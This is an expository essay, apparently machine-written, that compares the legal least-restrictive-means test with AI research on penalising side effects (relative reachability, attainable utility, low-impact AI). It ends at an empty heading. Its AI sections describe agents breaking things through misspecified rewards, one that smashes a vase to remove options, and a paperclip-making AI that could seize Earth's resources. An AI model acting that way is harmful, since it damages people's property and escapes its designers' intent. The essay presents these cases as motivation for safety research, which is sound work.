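# The least-restrictive-means test in law and side-effect avoidance in AI: two accounts of minimal intrusion

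## What do lawyers and AI researchers each mean by minimal intrusion?

Minimal intrusion is the principle that anyone pursuing a legitimate aim should do no more damage than the aim requires. Constitutional lawyers have turned it into a test, called the necessity test or the least-restrictive-means test. When a law restricts a person's freedom, judges in many countries ask whether the state could have reached its goal by a milder route, and they may strike the law down if it could. Some AI researchers work on a problem that sounds similar, which is how to build a machine that finishes a task and leaves the rest of its surroundings alone. They usually use an impact penalty, a number subtracted from the machine's score that depends on how much the machine changes its surroundings.

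### How a state may limit a right

A few rights have no exceptions. Under European human rights law, for example, no public interest can justify torture. Most rights can be limited, which means that a state may narrow what people can do under them, but it must justify doing so. A city may keep a march away from a hospital entrance without denying that people have a right to assemble. *The Principle of Proportionality*, a guide from the British Institute of Human Rights (BIHR), lists freedom of assembly among the rights that public bodies may limit. A statute, police order or other official act that limits a right is called a measure.

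Courts in Germany, Canada, Israel and many other countries use a fixed sequence of questions, the proportionality test, to decide whether a limit on a right is justified. The German Constitutional Court was the first to use it extensively for fundamental rights, according to Bilchitz in *Necessity and proportionality* (2014). In one of that court's cases, the German state required tobacco manufacturers to print health warnings on cigarette packets, and the court had to decide whether this was a justified limit on their freedom to carry on their trade.

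The judges first ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim, and protecting people from the risks of smoking is one. That is enough in Germany, but Canadian courts also require the aim to be important enough to override a constitutional right. The judges then assess suitability, which means the measure must have a rational connection to its aim. A warning on the packet plainly has one, since smokers will see it. Third, they apply the necessity test. In the German court's formulation, a statute passes only if the legislature had no other equally effective means that infringed the right less, or not at all. Finally, in the balancing step, they weigh what the measure gains against the harm it does to the right. Robert Alexy, a legal theorist who has written a leading account of this kind of reasoning, considers the burden on the manufacturers minor and the damage from smoking large, and agrees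 with the court that the outcome is obvious.

Bilchitz thinks Alexy moves too quickly through the third step, necessity. The state could have made the manufacturers contribute to public education or to a big advertising campaign. Neither would have required a change to the packets, and in Bilchitz's view a campaign would probably also have worked better. If he is right, a court that applied the necessity test literally might have to strike the warnings down before reaching the balancing that makes the case look easy. The example depends on a compulsory payment burdening a company less than a printed warning does, which is open to argument. How literally to apply the test is one of the main disputes about it.

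The third step, necessity, rules out harm that isn't needed to achieve the aim. The fourth, balancing, weighs the remaining harm against the benefit of the aim. Suppose a city could stop a little littering in its parks only by banning every demonstration there. The ban would pass the necessity test, because nothing milder would work, but it would fail the balancing test, because its harm would be far out of proportion to the litter it prevented. Testing necessity first can also spare judges the balancing step. Jackson (2015) points out in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality* that a court need not weigh the right against the public interest unless the two conflict, and they don't conflict if a milder measure would serve the interest just as well.

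Courts do not always follow this outline. Jackson notes that South Africa's Constitutional Court has declined to go through the questions one at a time and makes an overall assessment instead. Legal philosophers have not settled the structure either. *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing* (2025) examines whether the state has to choose a less intrusive means or the least intrusive one.

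The United States has no general proportionality test. Its courts first decide how closely to scrutinize a law. Karst's encyclopedia entry, *Least Restrictive Means Test*, describes the levels of scrutiny. At the most permissive level, a law need only be a rational means to a legitimate purpose. A law that discriminates by sex must have a substantial relation to an important purpose. At the most demanding level, called strict scrutiny, a law must be "necessary" to a compelling state interest. Courts apply this level to racial classifications, among other things, and it contains the American version of the necessity test. Judges ask whether the law has "narrow tailoring" and whether "less restrictive alternatives" exist. Coenen (2017), in *More Restrictive Alternatives*, observes that courts will often strike down a suspect law if such an alternative is available.

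So an American court and a Canadian one may ask nearly the same question about alternatives. But on Jackson's account, strict scrutiny lacks the separate last step, in which judges decide whether the gain is worth the harm to the right even when no milder measure exists. The outcome under strict scrutiny therefore presumably depends more on the search for alternatives.

### Agents, rewards and side effects

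In AI research, an agent is a program that repeatedly acts on its surroundings to pursue a goal. It may steer a robot or move a marker around a grid on a screen. Much of the work on side effects concerns agents that learn through reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard vocabulary. At any moment the environment is in some state *s*, which includes facts such as where the robot is and whether a nearby vase is intact. The agent picks an action *a*, such as a step to the left. A reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) gives the numerical reward for taking that action in that state, and a transition function *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability that the next state will be *s′*. A discount factor γ,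 between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In an invented example, a robot earns a reward of 1 only for reaching the far side of a room. The direct path takes five steps and runs through a vase, while the path around the vase takes seven. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the direct path is worth 0.9⁵, about 0.59, and the detour 0.9⁷, about 0.48. Training will therefore favour the direct path, and the robot will break the vase without having malfunctioned. The designer left the vase out of the reward, and anything left out has zero weight.

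Researchers call a reward like this misspecified because it differs from what the designer wanted, so even an agent that maximised it perfectly would behave badly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) traces side effects to misspecified rewards. It suggests that a designer who writes "perform task X" usually wants something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints". The designer could deduct points for breaking the vase, but nobody can list every kind of damage to penalise. A robot can also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, adds scratched furniture and collisions with people.

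AI researchers are interested in a general rule against disturbing things, and Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to think one might work. First, side effects resemble each other across tasks more than the tasks do. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture. Second, the present arrangement of a room probably reflects what somebody wanted, so an accidental change is more likely to make it worse than better. The second reason is a claim about averages, and it plainly fails in some rooms.

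Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, defined a side effect in an interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, as an impact on the environment that the agent did not need to make in order to achieve its objective. Two examples from the 2018 paper illustrate this definition. In the first, an agent has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands in the shortest path. By default the agent would break the vase, which is irreversible. This is a side effect because the agent could reach B without breaking it, in slightly more time. In the second, an agent has to make an omelette. Breaking the eggs is also irreversible, but it is part of the task because there is no way to make an omelette from whole eggs.

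Irreversibility therefore can't be the test for a side effect, so Krakovna and colleagues prefer penalizing irreversible changes to banning them. A ban would protect the vase, but it would also forbid the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. In the invented case above, a penalty of 0.2 for breaking the vase would bring the direct path down to 0.39, below the detour. An omelette worth 1 would still be well worth cooking after the same penalty for breaking the eggs.

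*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) defines negative side effects differently from Krakovna, as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, and accepts that some are unavoidable. It cites a real case in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. That was a side effect under either definition. The definitions differ on damage that is both unwelcome and unavoidable, such as the hole a robot must drill to run a cable through a wall. Krakovna's definition excludes the hole because the task requires it. A lawyer would say that the hole passes the necessity test, which leaves the question of whether the cable is worth the damage.

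*Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), a study of agents that run on large language models, cites Amodei's and Krakovna's papers for the idea of an action that removes options. It applies the idea to cases where merely looking something up can prevent the agent from making a change it will need later.

### The shared idea and the first difference

Lawyers and AI researchers both object to harm that the aim does not require, and both identify such harm by pointing to a milder way of reaching the aim. In the vase example the milder way is the detour, and in Bilchitz's argument about cigarette packets it is the advertising campaign. The objection does not apply to the eggs, because no milder way exists.

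The resemblance weakens when it comes to who makes the choice. A court reviews a law that a legislature has already passed, after someone whose right it limits brings a challenge, and decides whether the law can stand. Judges who find a milder alternative are second-guessing elected politicians, often on matters the politicians know better. Bilchitz takes that concern seriously. Jackson answers that judges are checking that rights have had proper attention, not replacing the legislature's judgment with their own.

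An impact penalty involves no reviewer, and the agent never has to give reasons. The designer sets the penalty in advance, and the agent weighs it against the task reward at every step. This single calculation covers both necessity and balancing, which a court would consider separately. If the omelette were worth only 0.1 and breaking the eggs carried a penalty of 0.2, the agent would not cook at all, even though breaking eggs is the only way to make an omelette.

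The legal test also shapes choices before anyone makes them. According to BIHR, British officials must themselves consider the alternatives and choose the least restrictive one. But they know that a judge may later ask them about that choice.

The answers to four questions show how similar the two ideas are. What state of affairs should we compare an action with to decide whether it is intrusive? How much success may we give up to reduce intrusion, given that even walking around the vase takes some time? Whose interests count, and does every change matter or only harm to somebody? Who has to find the milder alternative and show that it would work?

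Published work seldom compares the two methods directly, so a comparison has to draw mostly on two separate literatures. Work that combines law and AI more often concerns what people do with the technology. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* applies the European Union's version of the proportionality test to the evaluation of AI models for risk, and *Using Human Rights Law to Inform States' Decisions to Deploy AI* applies a related three-part test to governments that want to use AI. Both papers examine choices made by people rather than by an AI agent.

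Other writers bring law into the design of AI systems. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey research on building systems that follow legal rules and methods. They count proportionality analysis among the ways law settles conflicts between values, and they find that current approaches to AI alignment largely lack the ability to settle such conflicts. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) comes closer to a necessity test, though only for personal data. Under its rule, an agent should process no more personal data than the user's task requires, unless the user knowingly agrees.

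The closest proposal is probably the one by Bajgar and Horenovsky in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2023). They would have an AI system predict whether a plan infringes someone's rights and subtract a penalty from its reward in proportion to the risk. For a right that the system should respect with probability at least *p*, they suggest a penalty of *R*max/*p*, where *R*max is the most the task could earn. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, a plan that was certain to infringe the right would lose at least as much as the task could earn. They mention proportionality tests as a way to decide conflicts between rights and public interests, but they cite none of the research on impact penalties. They would also have a system that is unsure whether its plan is permissible choose an alternative that clearly is, or ask a human. That rule covers doubt about what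 is allowed, but their scheme has no separate step to check whether a permitted plan could have done the same job with less harm.

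## How does a court decide that no less restrictive measure would do?

Courts check whether a less restrictive measure would have achieved the same aim, and Bilchitz divides this check into four parts. A court first identifies the alternatives that were possible (possibility). It then considers how well each would serve the aim and drops those that would not serve it well enough (instrumentality). Next it estimates how much the measure and the remaining alternatives restrict the right (impact). Finally it compares them on effectiveness and impact and decides whether the state had a better option (comparativity). Bilchitz argues that none of these parts is purely a matter of fact.

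### Which alternatives were possible?

The more alternatives a court considers, the harder a law becomes to defend. Logical possibility is far too broad a standard for choosing them. It is logically possible for people to fly without aircraft, but no sensible court would strike down a transport law for that reason. Bilchitz considers physical possibility too broad as well, since a city could carry people over the streets in cable cars if it ignored the cost.

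That leaves practical feasibility, which is vaguer and easier for a government to abuse. Many alternatives cost a little more than the measure the state chose, so a government can nearly always claim that it can't afford them. It can also object that an alternative would provoke protests. If courts accepted that objection too readily, a hostile majority could block any accommodation of a minority by protesting. Bilchitz proposes that each side present its leading alternatives to the court, and that the judges give reasons whenever they find one unfeasible.

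South Africa's Constitutional Court faced this problem in *S v Williams*, a mid-1990s case about sentencing juvenile offenders to whipping. The state argued that it had few other sentences to choose from and lacked the facilities and staff to carry them out. Justice Langa, writing for the majority, agreed that the court had to consider the available resources, because an option in a statute may not exist in practice. But he also thought it important for the state to provide the resources the country needed to live up to its constitution. After discussing correctional supervision and community service, the court concluded, in a passage reproduced in End Corporal Punishment's *South Africa 1994 and 2000 Constitutional Court judgments*, that the justice system had enough sentencing options without whipping.

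If the judges had taken the existing budget as fixed, a government could have made whipping "necessary" by not paying for probation officers. But *Williams* isn't a pure example of the necessity test, because the court also found juvenile whipping cruel, inhuman and degrading, and might well have reached the same result even if the alternatives had been poor.

### What is the measure for?

A court can't say how well an alternative would work until it has decided what the measure is meant to achieve. A German case from 1980 shows why the purpose matters. The Chocolate Products Act banned the sale of foods that buyers might confuse with chocolate because of their appearance, taste or smell. According to Quimbee's *Chocolate Candy Case*, a summary of the judgment, an association that fought unfair competition used the act to seek an injunction against a maker of Easter and Christmas sweets consisting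 mainly of puffed rice with cocoa powder. The Constitutional Court held that the ban was unnecessary because a label would protect buyers from confusion just as effectively and interfere less with the manufacturers' rights.

A label may not work "just as effectively" as a ban, since some shoppers never read labels, and how equal two measures have to be is itself disputed. But the result also depended on how the court described the aim, which was to protect consumers from mistaken purchases. If the judges had said the aim was to keep imitation chocolate out of the shops, no label could have achieved it, so the ban would have been necessary almost by definition. If they had said it was to help people shop wisely, a poster campaign about reading ingredients would also have been a candidate, even if it did little for somebody buying an Easter egg in a hurry.

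Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, observes that the more specifically a court describes a law's aim, the harder it is to find a milder way to achieve it. A government defending a law therefore has reason to describe its aim narrowly, and a challenger has reason to describe it broadly. Barak thinks courts should use the law's actual purpose, but Bilchitz replies that judges usually have to construct that purpose themselves. In a 2009 Canadian case, Justice McLachlin warned courts against accepting a description so exact that it would "effectively immunize the law from scrutiny".

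### How deeply does each option cut?

To tell whether a measure interferes with the core of a right or only its margins, a court needs an account of what the right protects and why. Bilchitz complains that judges are often unwilling to give one, which leaves them without a clear basis for calling one measure milder than another.

He does think a rough ranking is possible, and he points to Alexy's three grades of minor, moderate and serious. The duty to print health warnings on cigarette packets is minor, and a ban on selling a product would presumably rank higher. The scale can therefore separate a ban from a label, but not a large health warning from a slightly smaller one, since both are minor. Yet a court that took the necessity test literally would have to ask whether the smaller warning would do.

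A measure fails the final comparison if an alternative serves the aim as well and restricts the right less. An alternative that restricts the right more can't defeat the measure. The harder case is an alternative that restricts the right less but serves the aim somewhat less well. Under the German formula, it can't defeat the measure at this step. Bilchitz would let the court weigh the loss to the aim against the gain for the right, which brings a limited form of balancing into the necessity test itself.

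### Why rights might require the test

Alexy argues that a court that recognises rights as principles is already committed to the necessity test, because the test follows from the nature of those rights. A person either obeys or breaks a rule, such as a speed limit. Principles are "norms which require that something be realized to the greatest extent possible", within the limits of the facts and of other legal norms. On Alexy's account, most constitutional rights are principles, and so are the public aims that compete with them. Following Alexy, Bilchitz calls principles optimisation requirements.

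The chocolate case shows how the derivation works. The two principles are the manufacturers' freedom to carry on their trade and consumer protection. Alexy takes a ban and a label to protect consumers about equally well, but the label restricts trade less. Replacing the ban with the label would therefore increase the freedom to trade without reducing consumer protection. A legislature that keeps the ban is not realising the freedom to trade to the greatest extent possible, and so it violates that principle. Economists call a change in which somebody gains and nobody loses a Pareto improvement. Because nobody loses, a court that finds such a change can skip the balancing step.

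The argument needs two premises, and Bilchitz disputes one of them by saying that "optimisation" is a metaphor here. A company can optimise its profit because it can count money, but nobody can count units of consumer protection or freedom to trade in the same way. If so, the court is making a judgment when it says that a label and a ban serve the aim equally, and people who value consumer protection highly may disagree. The other premise is that rights are principles, though the absolute prohibition of torture looks more like a rule.

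### Less intrusive or least intrusive?

Justice Blackmun of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1979 that a judge "would be unimaginative indeed" who could not think of something slightly less drastic in almost any case. Bilchitz takes this warning seriously. Few laws would survive if any slightly milder and equally effective alternative could defeat them.

Alexy replies that the test only rules out unnecessary sacrifices of rights and does not require the best possible law. If a label would achieve the same purpose as a ban, the legislature may choose the label or another measure that is equally mild or milder. Bilchitz doubts that this gives the legislature much choice, because the replacement would have to pass the same test.

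The disagreement is easier to follow in symbols. Let *E*(*x*) stand for how well an option *x* serves the aim, and *R*(*x*) for how much it restricts the right. A measure *m* fails the strict version of the test if there is any possible alternative *a* for which

*E*(*a*) ≥ *E*(*m*) and *R*(*a*) < *R*(*m*).

Suppose a sales ban, a large label and a small label would serve the aim equally well, with restriction scores of 8, 3 and 2. The ban fails because the large label is less restrictive. If the legislature then adopts the large label, that fails too, because the small label is less restrictive still. Only the small label survives. So when a court considers every possible alternative, a rule against using a measure when a *less* restrictive one would do is the same as a rule requiring the *least* restrictive one, and Bilchitz is right about the logic. But in an actual case the court may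 consider only some of the options. If neither the challenger nor anyone else thinks of the small label, a law requiring the large one will pass the test.

Lawyers have used "less" and "least" loosely. Barak (2012), in *Necessity*, notes that the test is also called "the less restrictive means", and then defines it as a duty to choose the means that would least limit the right.

Anja Dekhuijzen and Paul De Hert address this question for European data protection law in *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing* (October 2025). According to a summary by LSTS, their research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains both standards. The EU's Court of Justice applies a "less intrusive" standard under Article 6(1)(f), which lets an organisation process personal data for its legitimate interests. Article 5(1)(c), the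 rule on data minimisation, requires the least intrusive means.

A hypothetical shop that wants to film its entrance to deter thieves shows how the two standards could work together. Under the first article, someone might object that a lock or a guard would protect the stock just as well without recording customers. If no such alternative would work and the shop installs a camera, the second article requires it to keep the recording to a minimum, perhaps by pointing the camera only at the door and deleting the footage quickly. Requiring the least intrusive option may be more reasonable under the second article, because the shop can gradually narrow the camera's view and shorten the storage time until any further reduction would make the recording useless. A legislature choosing between a ban, a tax and a public campaign can't make that kind of gradual adjustment from one to another.

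EU institutions also apply the stronger wording to legislation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2017) has published a checklist for assessing new laws that involve personal data. Its fourth step is to choose the option that is "effective and least intrusive", and another part of the guide is headed "measures should be strictly necessary".

### The test in Germany, Canada and Strasbourg

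Canada's Supreme Court said in *R v Oakes* (1986) that the means should impair the right "as little as possible". Read by itself, this phrase is stricter than the German formula, because it does not require the alternative to work equally well. Bilchitz still treats the two as versions of one strict test. Neither court applies its wording with full rigour. The German court gives the legislature some discretion to judge what is necessary, and the Canadian court has accepted the legislature's judgment when it had a reasonable basis.

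Canadian judges do much of their weighing in the necessity test, while German judges reserve it for the balancing step. Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German Constitutional Court, criticises the Canadian practice because he thinks judges risk deceiving themselves when they make value judgments in a test that looks neutral. Bilchitz largely sides with the Canadians, arguing that judges can't keep value judgments out of the necessity test anyway.

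The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against the states that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. It seldom treats necessity as a separate step, and has generally considered milder measures as one element in an overall balance, as the blog Strasbourg Observers (2013) explains. But Lavrysen (2018), in *On sledgehammers and nutcrackers*, quotes very strict wording from two 2012 judgments. In one, the court required authorities to choose the means that cause "the least possible prejudice" to a right. In the other, it said that a state must rule out any alternative that would do less damage and fulfil the same aim.

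Lavrysen finds that the court has not applied these statements consistently. Sometimes it requires the state to adopt the milder measure, which he calls a substantive test, and sometimes only to consider one, which he calls a procedural test. A 2018 judgment against Turkey contains both. Security forces had killed the applicants' children, and the parents wanted to bury them in the city of Siirt. The governor refused because of disturbances at the cemetery there. The parents suggested another city, Batman, but the authorities rejected it without giving reasons. They had the bodies buried at night in a third place, without the parents or a religious ceremony. The court began with the strict rule that no milder alternative may exist, but it based its finding of a violation on the authorities' failure to consider alternatives properly.

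Judge Lemmens agreed with the result but objected to the rule. He wrote that, taken literally, it would leave a government only one lawful option in every situation, when states should have some choice of means. He would treat the failure to use a milder measure as one factor among others. But he thought that for measures as egregious as these burials, failing even to consider an alternative was enough to establish a violation.

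The procedural test has its own weakness, as a Hungarian case from the same month shows. A trade union wanted 50 to 100 people to demonstrate on a part of the road to Budapest airport that traffic did not use. The police banned the demonstration, and the court found a violation mainly because they had not considered ways to let it go ahead safely. Three judges dissented on this point, saying the police had suggested another location. Lavrysen thinks such disagreements are hard to avoid. A state can satisfy the test with paperwork if the court accepts any show of consideration. But to judge whether the consideration was good enough, the court has to form its own view of the alternatives, which makes the test substantive again. The court had not settled the matter when he wrote in 2018.

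### Strict scrutiny and the Playboy case

American courts use the strong wording and, at least in free speech cases, apply it strictly. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court majority says that a law under strict scrutiny must be "the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling state interest". The test also applies to some burdens on religion. The First Amendment Encyclopedia gives the example of *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015), in which the Supreme Court invalidated an Arkansas prison policy that did not allow inmates even a short beard.

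*United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) concerned pictures and sound from pay-per-view sex channels that leaked onto nonsubscribers' televisions. To protect children, Congress had required cable companies to scramble such channels fully or show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The neighbouring section of the same act already let every household have a channel blocked on request. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group*, the Court accepted that the government had a compelling interest. It still struck the restriction down because blocking on request was less restrictive.

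The judges had little difficulty with two of Bilchitz's four parts. The alternative, blocking on request, was plainly possible, since Congress had already enacted it, and plainly milder, because it left adults who wanted the channels free to watch them in the daytime. The judges disagreed about how well it would work. Justice Breyer, dissenting, denied that a less restrictive alternative existed and read the two sections as working together to help parents protect their children from accidental exposure. His objection has force, because blocking on request does nothing for a child whose parents never make the request. Whether it serves the aim therefore depends on whether the aim is to help parents who act or to protect every child.

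Laws seldom survive this test. In free speech cases, the majority in *Paxton* counted one law that had satisfied strict scrutiny, a statute against giving material support to foreign terrorist organisations, which the Court upheld in 2010. Another law, about judicial candidates asking for campaign donations, survived in 2015, but only four of the justices who voted to uphold it thought that strict scrutiny applied. Because the test is so hard to pass, much of the dispute is over whether a court should apply it.

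### Age checks after *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

*Paxton* was such a dispute, over a 2023 Texas law that requires commercial websites to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. Visitors must show government identification or let the site use transaction records, such as those from a job or a mortgage. Sites that don't comply risk penalties of up to $10,000 a day. At least 21 other states have similar laws. A trade association for the pornography industry, several website companies and a performer sued, arguing that the law hindered adults from seeing material they had a right to see.

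The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law because it thought Texas could instead encourage parents to install filtering software. Supreme Court precedent supported this reasoning. In 2004 the Court had found a federal law against similar online material likely unconstitutional because the government could not rule out that filters would protect children just as well. The appeals court applied the most permissive level of scrutiny and let the Texas law stand. On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court also upheld the law, 6–3, but under intermediate scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that this test was less stringent than the one the Court used in 2004.

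Justice Thomas's majority opinion reaches that level by starting from the states' power to keep minors from material that is obscene for minors. A power to forbid something includes the ordinary means of enforcing the ban, and proof of age is one of these, as it is for alcohol or a driving licence. The majority concludes that adults have no right to see such material without proving their age. Adults do have a right to see it once they have proved their age, and the check burdens that right, but only as a by-product of regulating something the constitution does not protect. The majority compares this to an old ban on destroying draft cards, which also stopped people from burning theirs in protest. It says the earlier cases were different because those laws amounted to outright bans on speech between adults.

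The US Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a law advance an important interest and not burden "substantially more speech than necessary". This test does not require the least restrictive means, so the Court did not examine how well the challengers' alternatives would work. The challengers had proposed filtering software, or a rule that internet providers block adult sites unless a household opts in. The Court said the law would stand "even assuming these approaches are equally or more effective". The challengers also argued that face scans would raise fewer privacy concerns than identity documents. The majority left open whether Texas already permitted face scans, since the state did not have to pick the least restrictive method.

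Under the German formula, an equally effective but milder alternative would have been enough to defeat the law. Intermediate scrutiny still excludes some measures. Texas conceded that it could not demand an affidavit from a visitor's biological parent as proof of age, and the majority gave this as an example of the kind of abuse its test would rule out.

Justice Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, thought the case called for strict scrutiny because the law picks out speech by its content and burdens adults' access to it. She distinguished showing a card at the door of a club from identifying yourself to a pornography site, which might sell the information or lose it to hackers. She also accused the majority of circular reasoning, because it defined the adults' right as already subject to the age check and then found that the check did not directly burden the right. The accusation has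 some force, since the majority's argument for intermediate scrutiny depends on the claim that adults have no right to avoid the check. The majority supports that claim with the long and largely unchallenged practice of checking ages in shops, which it feared strict scrutiny would endanger.

Kagan thought Texas's law might survive even under strict scrutiny. If filters proved much less effective than age checks, a court would set them aside and ask only whether another, equally effective kind of age check would burden adults less. If none would, the law would stand. The majority thought that laws fail strict scrutiny in all but extraordinary circumstances, and that a version lenient enough to uphold laws like Texas's would weaken the protection of speech elsewhere.

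*Paxton* concerns speech that the First Amendment protects for adults but not for children. The majority agreed with Kagan that when speech is fully protected, a content-based burden receives the same scrutiny as a ban. A state that made adults identify themselves before reading about politics would therefore still have to show that no less restrictive measure would achieve its aim.

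## How do AI methods measure and penalise side effects?

Courts seldom put a number on how deeply a measure cuts into a right, and even Alexy's scale has only three grades. A reinforcement learning agent compares its options by their scores alone, so a designer who wants it to take the milder one has to turn the damage into a number. Most of the methods use the same formula. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and arrives in state *s′*, it receives

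*r*(*s*, *a*) − λ · *d*(*s′*, *b*).

Here *r* is the ordinary task reward. The baseline *b* is the state the designer compares the result with, such as the world before the agent started or the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure *d* turns the difference between *s′* and *b* into a number, and the penalty weight λ sets how much task reward the agent loses per unit of deviation. Some papers use β or μ instead of λ. The penalty of 0.2 for the broken vase in the earlier example could be a deviation of 0.5 multiplied by a weight of 0.4.

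*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses a baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard of performance. The baseline therefore need not be a good state. If a robot stands still while a house burns down, its deviation from an inaction baseline is zero.

### Two early proposals

Amodei and colleagues called a penalty of this kind an impact regularizer, and suggested a limited "budget" of impact as an alternative. The simplest version they considered penalised the distance between the present state and the initial state, but an agent with that penalty would resist changes that other people make. They also warned that the measured distance may depend on how the designer describes the world. For example, a spinning fan is always changing if the description records the position of its blades, but not if it records only that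 the fan is on.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising an agent's influence, so that a cleaning robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it never meant to use the water there. An existing measure of influence, called empowerment, expresses in bits how precisely an agent's actions control the future. But a button that cuts off the power to a million houses counts as only one bit, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. An agent penalised for empowerment might also smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

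In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017; paper dated 2015) imagined an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which could take over the Earth's resources to do it. They gave it a utility function rather than a list of prohibitions: *U* = *u* − μ*R*, where *u* rewards the task and *R* measures impact. They also capped *u* so that the AI could not make up for a huge impact with an even bigger success.

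The difficulty is that every action changes something. Armstrong and Levinstein tell of an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on election day. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by a hair. They don't want to count this as a high impact, because nobody could have predicted it. So they compare probabilities instead of outcomes. Let *X* be the event that someone switches the AI on, and let *V* be a list of the values of millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their definitions is

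*R* = max over *V* of |*P*(*V* | *X*) − *P*(*V* | not *X*)|.

*R* is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. An AI could hardly take over the world without changing some of the facts on the list. But somebody has to choose the facts, and the AI has to predict them. Armstrong and Levinstein's alternative is to take a large set of utility functions, each describing something people might care about, and check that switching on the AI makes little expected difference to any of them. The attainable utility measure resembles this alternative.

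### Unreachability and relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues gave the approach a form that they could test. Their measures depend on how easily an agent could get from one state to another. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

reach(*x*, *y*) = max over π of E[γ^*N*],

where π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), *N* is the number of steps the policy takes to get from *x* to *y*, and E means the average over chance events. If the best route takes three steps and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the reachability is 0.9³, about 0.73. If no route exists, it is 0. With γ set to 1, the length of the route stops mattering, and reachability is just the probability of ever getting there.

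The simplest deviation measure is unreachability:

*d*(*s′*, *b*) = 1 − reach(*s′*, *b*).

The unreachability penalty measures how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. With the discount factor γ set to 1, the penalty is zero for an action the agent can certainly undo, such as sliding a chair aside, but it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore the same as for breaking one, so an agent that can't avoid breaking the first has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Alexy's three grades have a milder version of this fault, as the example of the two sizes of health warning showed.

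Relative reachability looks at every state the agent might get to, instead of only the baseline:

*d*(*s′*, *b*) = (1/*n*) · Σ max(reach(*b*, *x*) − reach(*s′*, *x*), 0).

The sum runs over all *n* possible states *x*. Each term is how much harder *x* has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, or zero if it has become easier. The formula then takes the average of these terms.

Suppose a room has three vases, each either whole or broken. Ignoring the robot's position, the room has eight possible states. If all three vases are whole in the baseline, all eight states are reachable from it, since the robot can break any of the vases. Once the robot has broken one, it can no longer reach the four states in which that vase is whole, so with γ at 1 the deviation is 4/8, or 0.5. If it breaks all three, it can no longer reach seven of the eight states, and the deviation is 0.875. Unreachability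 would be 1 whether the robot broke one vase or all three.

So relative reachability penalises greater damage more heavily, but not in proportion. By the same arithmetic, in a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first adds 0.5 to the penalty and breaking the other ninety-nine adds slightly less than that in total. The measure also weights all states equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states people value, and learning those weights from human feedback. That would bring back some of the work of specifying what matters, which a general penalty was meant to avoid.

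### Attainable utility

Reaching a state is only one thing an agent might be able to do. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how well it could still pursue a range of other goals. They give the everyday example of a hike, which makes it impossible to get to the airport as quickly. Their method is called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each describing a goal other than the task. For each goal *i*, *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect by taking action *a* now and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty is

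λ · Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅).

The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's expected success at each goal, counting gains as well as losses. The denominator makes the result independent of the units the designer chose for the rewards.

Suppose an idle agent could still earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 on five auxiliary goals, a total of 3.5. After pushing a crate into a corner where it gets stuck, the agent could earn only 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6. The changes add up to 0.8, about 23% of 3.5. With λ at 0.67, the paper's default, the penalty for the push is about 0.15. If completing the task earns a reward of 1 and a gentler route takes only a step or two more, the agent will take that route.

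Relative reachability is roughly a special case of this measure, with one auxiliary goal for each state, a reward of 1 for reaching it, and only losses counted. Oddly, Turner and colleagues used random auxiliary goals. Their program assigned each state an arbitrary number between 0 and 1, with no information about what the designer cared about. They reasoned that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, a crate stuck in a corner is bad for any goal that needs the crate somewhere else, including goals the designer forgot to mention. If these abilities were unrelated, it would take an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect the crate, but five were enough in their test with a crate.

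A court starts from a named right, while a penalty with random goals protects whatever many different goals happen to need.

### The Box test

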